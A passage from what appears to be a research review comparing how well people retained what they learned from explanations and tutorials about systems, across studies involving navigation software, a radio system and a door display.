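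Only Kulesza and colleagues tested people again on a later day. Navigator users answered without its help, which shows that they had learned something, but they were tested in the same session. The estate agents, finance workers and robot teachers also had just one session, and Richter and colleagues say the long-term effect of their feedback is unknown.

The radio users who took the tutorial retained more than the office workers with the door display, who had usually stopped mentioning an unfamiliar signal a week after learning of it. However, the radio users had to retain what they learned for only five days and could practise throughout. The tutorial may also have been easier to retain because it explained how the parts of the radio system worked together, whereas the door display only listed signals. The radio users who had only learned the controls held less accurate beliefs, which lasted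 just as well.
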